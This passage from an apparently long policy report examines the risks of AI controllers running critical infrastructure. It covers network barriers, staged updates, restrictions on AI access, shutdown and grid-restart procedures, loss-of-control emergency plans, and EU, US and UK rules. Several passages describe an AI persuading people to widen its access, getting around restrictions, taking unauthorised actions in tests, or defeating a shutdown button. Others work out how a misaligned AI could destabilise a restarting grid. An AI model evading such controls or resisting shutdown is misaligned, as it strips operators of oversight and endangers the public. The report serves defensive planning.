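*Segmentation* divides a network into zones with barriers between them. It failed at the smaller Polish heat plant because a shared mobile network connected the plant to a wind farm. Owners therefore have to look for connections that don't appear on the official diagram. Finding them takes time, and each barrier blocks some useful traffic.

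A *one-way link*, or data diode, is stricter. It has only a transmitter on one side and only a receiver on the other, so no software change can make it carry a command back. It suits an AI system that only gives advice, but it rules out a cloud controller like Google's. To get the savings, staff would have to enter the system's recommendations by hand, which Google's operators had found too laborious.

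*Separate credentials* for each site keep one stolen password from giving access to all of them. They protected some of the operators' computers in the Polish attack. However, they take more work to manage, and a crew that can't find the right password during an emergency may lose time.

*Staged updates* limit the damage from a bad release. A company with 10,000 plants could update 100 in the first week, 1,000 in the second and the rest in the third. If a flaw appears within a week, it reaches only 100 plants. A flaw that appears only in a heatwave could still go unnoticed through all three stages in spring.

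Slow updates also leave known security holes open. Leo Simonovich of the equipment maker Siemens Energy argues in POWER that AI can find and exploit a weakness within 15 minutes, while infrastructure companies take months to discover and recover from an attack. He wants them to develop, test and install security patches faster and more often. A reasonable compromise is to release urgent patches quickly and retrained controllers slowly. But the CrowdStrike failure came from an update to a security product, so even an urgent patch needs a short trial on a few machines. An hour's trial would probably have caught that fault, because the computers crashed at once.

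*Different suppliers* prevent one flaw from stopping every plant, but may not reduce the average number of plants stopped. Suppose 1,000 plants use one supplier's controller, with a 0.1% chance each year of a flaw that stops them all. If a second supplier with the same chance takes over half of them, a flaw usually stops 500 plants instead of 1,000, but this happens about twice as often. The average is still one plant stopped per year. Splitting the plants helps if the grid or the repair crews can cope with 500 failures but not with 1,000.

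Diversity can also add weak points. An intruder who needs to get into only one plant now has two products in which to look for flaws, and staff have two sets of equipment to maintain. Because an intruder would have to defeat both products to get into all 1,000 plants, diversity protects better against a national disaster than against an ordinary break-in. Within a single machine, it can even make things worse, as it did in NASA's test of duplicate flight software.

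*Load caps* would limit how much electricity demand or generation one company could switch remotely. In the earlier example, Texas kept at least 2,700 megawatts (MW) in reserve. With a cap of 500 MW per company, the grid could lose the generation controlled by five companies and still have some reserve. But if virtual power plants grew to meet 10% of Texas's peak demand, or about 8,500 MW at the record level of August 2023, at least 17 companies would have to share the work. They would lose economies of scale, and the cap would achieve little if all 17 used the same cloud software.

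### Starting from the worst outcome

Engineers at Idaho National Laboratory developed *consequence-driven, cyber-informed engineering*, a method for protecting the most important equipment. The owner first identifies a few physical outcomes the organisation could not tolerate, such as the loss of a transformer that would take more than a year to replace. Engineers map the machines, people and suppliers involved, and work out how an intruder could use them to cause each outcome. They then change the design to remove the digital path, or at least block it.

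Closing a large valve on a city's water main too quickly can send a pressure wave through the pipe and burst it. A software limit on the valve's speed would help until an intruder or a faulty update changed it. No command can override a gearbox that needs four minutes to close the valve, so the gearbox works even if the engineers know nothing about the intruder or the AI.

The gearbox also makes the valve slower when operators need to close it quickly, for instance after a burst further along the main. Physical protections often have this drawback because they affect urgent commands and malicious ones alike. The analysis needs experienced staff and covers only the outcomes they think of. Each owner also does the analysis separately, so it can miss combined effects. No water company would list a 100-kilowatt pump starting as a disaster, but 10,000 of them starting together could disturb the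 grid.

### Restricting AI before its abilities are clear

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, apply the same caution to the AI system. They argue that owners and governments should restrict AI now instead of waiting to learn which abilities make it dangerous. Researchers don't agree on which abilities could lead to loss of control, what smaller skills each one requires or how much of each would be too much. Abilities that seem harmless might also be dangerous in combination.

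The team proposes three things to restrict:

- *Deployment context* is the combination of the place and the job. At a power station, transcribing old maintenance records is a low-stakes job, while operating the breakers is not.
- *Affordances* are the means of affecting the world that people give the system, such as a network connection to a pump.
- *Permissions* are what the system may do with those means, such as reading the pump's speed but not changing it.

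Affordances largely determine what this report calls reach, and permissions determine authority. The owner should ask whether the job requires each affordance and permission, and what else each would make possible. The team would reject some uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits.

Stix and colleagues present this as a practical approach that needs no complex or expensive technology. Its main drawback, which they acknowledge, is lost usefulness. An assistant that can't change a pump's speed can't save energy by doing so. Competition will also push owners to relax the rules. They also warn that a more capable system might persuade people to give it more access, or find a way around the restrictions.

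They expect these pressures to lead eventually to a "state of vulnerability", in which a capable system has enough access for one malfunction to cause a loss of control. They argue that most paths from there end in such a loss unless safeguards hold indefinitely. The argument is sound as far as it goes, since any constant risk will probably cause an accident eventually, but how long that takes depends on the size of the risk. At a risk of 5% a year, an accident becomes more likely than not after 14 years, and at 0.1% a year, after almost 700. The team doesn't estimate the risk, so an owner can't judge from its argument how urgent the restrictions are.

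### Switching off an AI that runs an essential service

If the restrictions fail, people need to be able to take back control of the service. A plant's owner can protect that plant by disconnecting it, even though the AI may still be running in one or more distant data centres. Someone first has to notice the problem, and staff then have to run the equipment by hand and eventually restore normal operation. Past failures give some idea of how long these steps take. Of those failures, only the unauthorised actions in AISI's tests were caused by AI.

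| Stage | Example | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Triton intruders moved through the refinery's networks | Almost a year before they reached the SIS computer |
| Isolation | AISI stopped its tests after an alert | About an hour |
| Manual operation | Crews restored power in Ukraine, 2015 | Up to about six hours |
| Restart | Operators rebuilt the Spanish and Portuguese grids, 2025 | Up to 16 hours |
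| Full repair | CrowdStrike's customers recovered from its update | Ten days for about 99% of sensors |

Detection is the most uncertain stage, because a controller that fails gradually may look normal for months. Isolation can be very quick if someone on site can pull a cable or turn a switch. The switch has to work without the controller's software, which the button in Palisade's robot dog experiment did not.

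Isolating 1,000 unstaffed sites is harder, since the command to disconnect may have to travel over the network that the AI is using. Each site could instead return to its local controls if it stops receiving a regular, signed message from the operators. But a communications failure would then switch every site at once, so the sites would need staggered delays to avoid disturbing the grid.

The best-known manual recovery took place in Ukraine. On 23 December 2015, intruders took over the control systems of three regional electricity companies and opened breakers at about 30 substations, cutting power to around 225,000 customers. They also disabled equipment that the control centres used to command the substations, so staff couldn't close the breakers remotely. The FBI notice mentions this blackout among attacks previously attributed to Russia.

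Crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand. Power returned within about six hours, but the companies worked without some of their remote controls for months. Recovery was quick because the breakers still had manual controls, the crews knew how to use them, and the intruders had not destroyed the heavy equipment. A company that has replaced its crews with remote control cannot count on recovering as quickly.

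### Restarting a dead grid

The Ukrainian companies could reconnect customers to a national grid that was still running. After a complete collapse, operators have to perform a *black start*. Most power stations need electricity for their pumps, fans and controls before they can generate any, so operators begin with the few that can start without outside power, often hydroelectric stations or small turbines with batteries or diesel engines. These send power to larger stations and form small islands of working grid, which operators gradually enlarge and join. Power from a neighbouring grid speeds up the process, as power from France and Morocco did for Spain.

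Operators reconnect customers in small blocks because a small grid has little inertia. Suppose an island has 0.5 gigawatts (GW) of generation running, with the same inertia constant of 4 seconds as in the earlier example. Adding 50 MW of demand makes the frequency fall at first by:

50 × 0.05 / (2 × 4 × 0.5) = 0.625 Hz per second

That is about twice as fast as a 1.5 GW jump in the 30 GW grid. Demand is also harder to predict after a blackout, because fridges and heaters that normally run at different times all run at once.

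A grid is therefore unusually vulnerable during a restart. An attacker or a misaligned AI could cause this 50 MW jump with 25,000 devices of 2 kW each, instead of the 750,000 in the earlier example. Operators would want to keep remotely controlled devices switched off until the grid was larger.

A restart plan also can't depend on the system that failed. If the software that coordinates the restart is in a data centre that has lost power, it can't run until the grid it is meant to restart is back. Operators can avoid this with written procedures, radios with their own batteries, and fuel stored at the stations that restart first. These cost money every year and may go unused for decades, but finding substitutes during a blackout would be nearly impossible.

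### The cost of disconnecting

Staff may hesitate to disconnect an AI system even when they can, because they will rarely be sure that it is dangerous. If leaving a dangerous system connected would cause damage *D*, and disconnecting it would cause losses *C*, it makes sense to disconnect when the probability of danger is higher than *C*/*D*. Greater dependence on the system raises *C*, and so raises the probability of danger needed to justify disconnecting it.

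Suppose the damage would be £2 million. A water company with trained operators might lose £20,000 by running its pumps by hand for a day, so it should disconnect the AI once the probability of damage exceeds 1%. For a company that no longer has such operators and would have to interrupt the water supply at a cost of £1 million, the threshold is 50%. The second company's AI is no more trustworthy, but its staff have reason to wait for much stronger evidence, and the damage may happen before they get it.

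Efficiency gains can create the same dependence even if no skill is lost. If better control lets a cooling plant serve 10% more buildings with the same chillers, the old control rules may not keep all of them cool. The owner would then have to trust the controller, cut off some customers, or pay for spare capacity, which would reduce the profit from the controller.

Regular practice reduces the losses from disconnecting a controller. A plant that ran without its learned controller for one day a month would lose about 3% of its savings, so a 13% energy saving would fall to about 12.6%. Switching back to the ordinary rules can be routine, as it was in Luo and colleagues' trials. Practising fully manual control is more expensive and carries risks, because people make mistakes in tasks they seldom do. Some tasks, such as correcting the grid's frequency within seconds, are too fast for people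 and need simple automatic controls as a backup.

### Planning for a loss-of-control emergency

An emergency that affects many companies at once also needs a plan that extends beyond individual plants. Gruetzemacher (2026) finds that very little research addresses what to do after an AI begins operating outside human control. Its framework covers both containing such a system and preparing infrastructure and institutions for one.

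In the RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) similarly conclude that governments and companies have no common way to recognise a loss of control incident and no clear threshold for declaring an emergency. Detection relies mainly on AI developers, whose tests may not show how a model behaves in real use. Models that anyone can download are even harder to monitor.

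RAND's team recommends that governments and developers agree on a definition and a set of warning signs. Developers should have clear procedures for raising the alarm, practise them regularly and prepare ways to contain a system quickly. Governments should consider making incident reports compulsory. They should also protect employees who report dangers, coordinate with other countries and improve information sharing, including about who has large amounts of computing power. The team warns that containment may fail if the AI gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it.

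China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). The listing doesn't show that anyone has practised responding to such an incident.

The strongest practical argument against such emergency powers is the harm a false alarm would do. An order to disconnect AI from every water and electricity company would interrupt services if the companies depended on it, and officials who had given the order by mistake would hesitate the next time. A graded response would reduce the harm. Companies could first freeze their controllers' setpoints, then block remote commands, and send crews to operate equipment by hand only if the danger continued. Freezing setpoints is safe for only a limited time, because weather and demand keep changing, so each company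 would need to know in advance how long its equipment could run that way.

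## What do laws and standards require?

In the United States and the European Union, large infrastructure operators and the makers of connected devices already have binding security duties. From December 2027, the EU will also regulate some AI that protects people or equipment. Most guidance on connecting AI to industrial machinery is voluntary. Because the rules usually apply to a single operator or product, many of them may not cover a controller that runs hundreds of small sites.

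### Guidance on AI in operational technology

CISA and eight partner agencies, including Australia's cyber security centre, published guidance on AI in operational technology on 3 December 2025. It gives infrastructure owners four principles: understand AI, consider whether it suits the plant, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and failsafes. The guidance is voluntary and changes no legal obligation.

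The agencies warn against letting language models make safety decisions as part of a wider concern about reliability. CISA also warns that AI can couple a plant's actions more tightly, which raises the risk of a cascading failure. It advises owners to check first whether an established technology would do the job.

The guidance makes people ultimately responsible for safety. Where AI changes control logic, owners should require a person to intervene at certain points, such as when two sensors disagree. They should also log the AI's actions under its own identity, so investigators can tell its commands from an operator's.

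If the AI's performance falls below a set threshold, the plant should return to conventional automation or manual control. Staff should know how to bypass the AI and should practise checking its output against other instruments or their own senses. A pump operator might notice an unusual vibration while the software shows no fault.

Some OT products now come with AI built in. CISA tells owners to demand contracts that require vendors to disclose these features, let the operator switch them off and state whether the product works without a constant connection to the vendor's cloud. A national grid company could probably get such terms, but a small water company has much less bargaining power.

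*Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology*, published by CISA and four other US government bodies in April 2026, gives advice on who should be able to connect to OT. Under *zero trust*, being inside a network is not enough to gain access. The system repeatedly checks the identity of anyone requesting access, and its designers assume that an intruder has already got in. The guidance recommends that owners limit and monitor every outside company's access, keep safety systems separate from control systems, and design each zone of the network to run without the others. A vendor that runs a learned controller from its cloud would count as an outside company.

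This guidance is also voluntary, and CISA wrote it mainly for US government organisations. It warns against copying office security measures into a plant. A routine network scan can take an old device offline, and a strict login rule could lock out an operator during an emergency. To guard against such lockouts, owners need emergency accounts that they monitor closely.

### AI as a safety component in the EU

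The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024 and imposes heavy duties on uses it classes as high-risk. High-risk uses include AI intended as a *safety component* in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

The supplier of such a system must manage its risks, train it on suitable data, keep technical records and make it accurate and secure. People must be able to oversee the system and stop it. After the sale, the supplier must monitor it and report serious incidents. The operator must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversight and suspend use if the system becomes dangerous. Suppliers of infrastructure systems normally certify their own compliance.

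These duties were due to start in August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. For AI inside products that already have their own safety laws, the date is 2 August 2028. AI in machinery, such as a robot's learned vision system, moves to the machinery rules. The European Commission must add equivalent requirements to those rules by the same date.

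The new regulation also has a grace period. If a supplier lawfully sells one unit before the deadline, it can keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. For example, a company could install one controller in November 2027 and a thousand more of the same model in 2028. A retrained system might lose this exemption if regulators treat retraining as a significant design change. Systems that public authorities use must comply by August 2030 in any case, according to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald.

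AI counts as a safety component if it is meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. AI that only improves efficiency or automates a task doesn't count unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A supplier of an energy-saving controller therefore has to consider what would happen if the controller failed.

The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 narrow the category further. McCann FitzGerald explains that a system is high-risk on this ground only if the operator is a "critical entity", which national governments designate under a separate directive. The same software at an undesignated plant falls outside the category. Operators don't have to tell suppliers they have been designated, though they can ask for compliance in their purchasing documents.

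The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page lists AI that adjusts traffic lights in response to traffic as high-risk, along with an AI pressure sensor in a water system. AI that forecasts electricity demand is not high-risk if separate equipment handles safety. Nor is a system that forecasts imbalances on the grid, perhaps 15 minutes ahead. The Commission accepts that this system's errors could mislead companies and affect the grid's stability, but excludes it because it has no direct link to the harm. That reasoning would exclude much of the indirect damage that a widely used AI system could do.

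Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), suppliers can't avoid the duties just by adding a person to approve the AI's decisions, because human involvement doesn't change what a system is for. The Commission would also treat several AI components as one system if they jointly shape a decision, even if they are separate agents. The guidelines could still change after the public consultation.

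### Security duties for operators and device makers

The EU's NIS2 Directive covers medium and large organisations in sectors such as energy, transport, water and health. An organisation generally counts as medium if it has at least 50 staff, or if its turnover and assets both exceed €10 million. The directive also covers some smaller organisations, such as a country's only provider of an essential service. EU countries had until October 2024 to put it into national law, and many were late.

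Operators under NIS2 must manage their security risks, including risks from suppliers, and plan how to keep working after an attack. They must give a first warning of a significant incident within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72. Senior managers must approve the security measures and can be held liable if the organisation breaks the rules.

From 11 December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act requires companies that make connected products to design them securely, sell them without known exploitable flaws and provide security updates, normally for at least five years. The duty to report flaws that attackers are exploiting started on 11 September 2026. The act also covers cloud software that a product needs in order to work, so it would apply to weaknesses like the server error that exposed thousands of DJI's vacuums. High-risk AI that meets the act's security requirements automatically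 meets those of the AI Act.

Both laws deal mainly with security, and even a controller that is very hard to hack can start every pump at the wrong moment. The details may change, because the EU is negotiating another package on data and cybersecurity, with agreement expected in the first half of 2027, according to the law firm Freshfields (2026).

### US rules for grids and cars

NERC writes reliability standards for the US grid, and they become mandatory once the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. They cover the high-voltage network, generally 100 kilovolts and above, and the companies registered to own or run it. They don't cover local distribution. Penalties can exceed $1 million a day for each violation.

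The standards don't ban AI or set special tests for it, but they require certified operators in the control rooms that run the network. An AI system could therefore advise those operators or automate part of their work, but it couldn't replace them entirely. NERC has published a white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time operation, but it is not enforceable.

Under one of NERC's security standards, a control centre that runs a combined 1,500 MW or more of generation within one interconnected grid has to meet stricter requirements, even if each power station is small. But this rule applies to registered generators, not to a company that controls customers' pumps and heaters.

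A US Commerce Department rule issued in January 2025 bans new passenger vehicles whose connectivity or automated driving software comes from companies linked to China or Russia, starting with model year 2027. The ban extends to connectivity hardware from model year 2030. Carmakers under Chinese or Russian control can't sell connected cars in the United States from model year 2027, even if they build them there.

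The rule is meant to stop a foreign government from commanding a fleet of cars through their manufacturer, which is also the worry about Chinese inverters. It doesn't limit how many cars an American or German company can update at once, and it wouldn't prevent an accidental fault in such an update.

### Britain's limits on combined demand

Britain has a rule that directly addresses many devices acting together. Since June 2022, new home and workplace car chargers sold in Great Britain have had to wait a random time, by default up to ten minutes, before they start charging. As with the water pumps discussed earlier, the delay turns a sudden jump in demand, 7 gigawatts for a million 7-kilowatt chargers, into a gradual rise. The owner can override the delay, and anyone able to rewrite the charger's software could remove it.

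The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the UK government introduced in November 2025, would also base security duties on size. As introduced, it would cover any company that can remotely control at least 300 MW of smart appliances, such as car chargers and heat pumps. A company with 100,000 customers at 3 kW each would reach that threshold, although each customer's load is too small to matter to the grid on its own.

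### A controller at 600 small sites

Suppose a supplier with 80 staff runs a learned controller for 600 small sites in the EU, including cold stores, workshops and 200 local water companies. Each site has fewer than 50 staff, low turnover and 500 kW of pumps or chillers. No government has designated any of these sites as a critical entity. The controller runs in the supplier's cloud and moves electricity use to cheaper hours. Together, the sites can switch 300 MW.

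| Rule | Duties for each site | Duties for the supplier | Must anyone assess the combined effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI guidance from CISA and its partners | None, only advice | None, only advice | No |
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | None | None | No |
| NIS2 | Usually none | Probably security and incident reporting | Not explicitly |
| Cyber Resilience Act | None | Secure design, updates and reporting of flaws | No |
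| NERC standards, if the sites were in the United States | None | Normally none | Only as part of the grid operator's general duties |
| UK bill, if the sites were in Britain | None | Security duties, if the equipment counts as smart appliances | Not explicitly, but the threshold counts the total |

NIS2 probably covers the supplier because it has more than 50 staff and manages its customers' control systems remotely. The supplier should therefore plan for an intruder who takes control of all 600 sites. It is less clear whether NIS2 also requires it to plan for a bad decision by a controller that nobody has hacked. EU authorities can choose to carry out joint assessments of critical supply chains under NIS2, but a supplier this small is unlikely to prompt one.

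The AI Act's rule on combining components doesn't clearly help either, because it applies to parts that shape the same decision, and this controller makes a separate decision for each site. If the supplier had built it on one of the largest general-purpose models, that model's developer would have to assess systemic risks across the EU. A narrow controller like the one Luo and colleagues built would not trigger that duty.

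The grid operator comes closest to being responsible for the total, since it has to keep the grid stable whatever customers do. But none of the rules in the table requires the supplier to tell the operator that 600 customers share a controller. In the United States, a 2020 FERC order partly addresses this. Companies that combine small devices to sell services in regional electricity markets must share information about those devices, and the local utility can review the risks to its network. The review doesn't cover a controller used only to lower customers' bills, because no services are sold in those markets.

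### Is existing safety law enough?

Those who think existing rules are enough can point out that a plant's owner is already responsible for running it safely, whether the controller is a person, a program or an AI model. Standards such as IEC 61508 require protection that works when the controller fails. Grid operators hold reserves for sudden changes much larger than 300 MW. Under the EU's revised product liability rules, which cover products sold from 9 December 2026, software counts as a product, so a supplier may have to compensate people its defective AI injures.

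Extra rules also have drawbacks. If each of the 600 sites had to commission its own AI assessment, many would give up the energy savings. EU lawmakers narrowed the definition of a safety component partly because they thought the old one could class too many systems as high-risk.

The opposing argument is that suppliers can meet all these duties without anyone examining the risk they share. If five suppliers with 300 MW each build their controllers on the same model, one flaw could switch 1.5 GW, the same amount as in the earlier example of a frequency drop. Each supplier would see at most a fifth of that. Five companies with 290 MW each would fall below even the British threshold.

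Liability is a weak substitute, because it applies only after the damage and a small supplier can't pay for a large accident. Van der Merwe's estimate implies that a blackout costs about $140 per person per day, so a one-day blackout affecting a million people would cost about $140 million. If a court held a company with 80 staff responsible for the whole loss, the company would probably go bankrupt long before it had paid.

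The second argument is stronger for shared controllers, although existing law covers most dangers within a single plant. A government could close the gap without regulating every small site. It could require the few suppliers, rather than their thousands of customers, to report how much equipment they can command and which underlying model they use. The grid operator would then assess any model that commands more than a threshold amount of equipment across all suppliers.

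A threshold in megawatts would still miss harm that has little to do with electricity. If a faulty update stopped the pumps at all 200 water companies, the grid would lose at most 100 MW of demand and should cope easily, but the towns those companies serve would all need water tankers on the same day.
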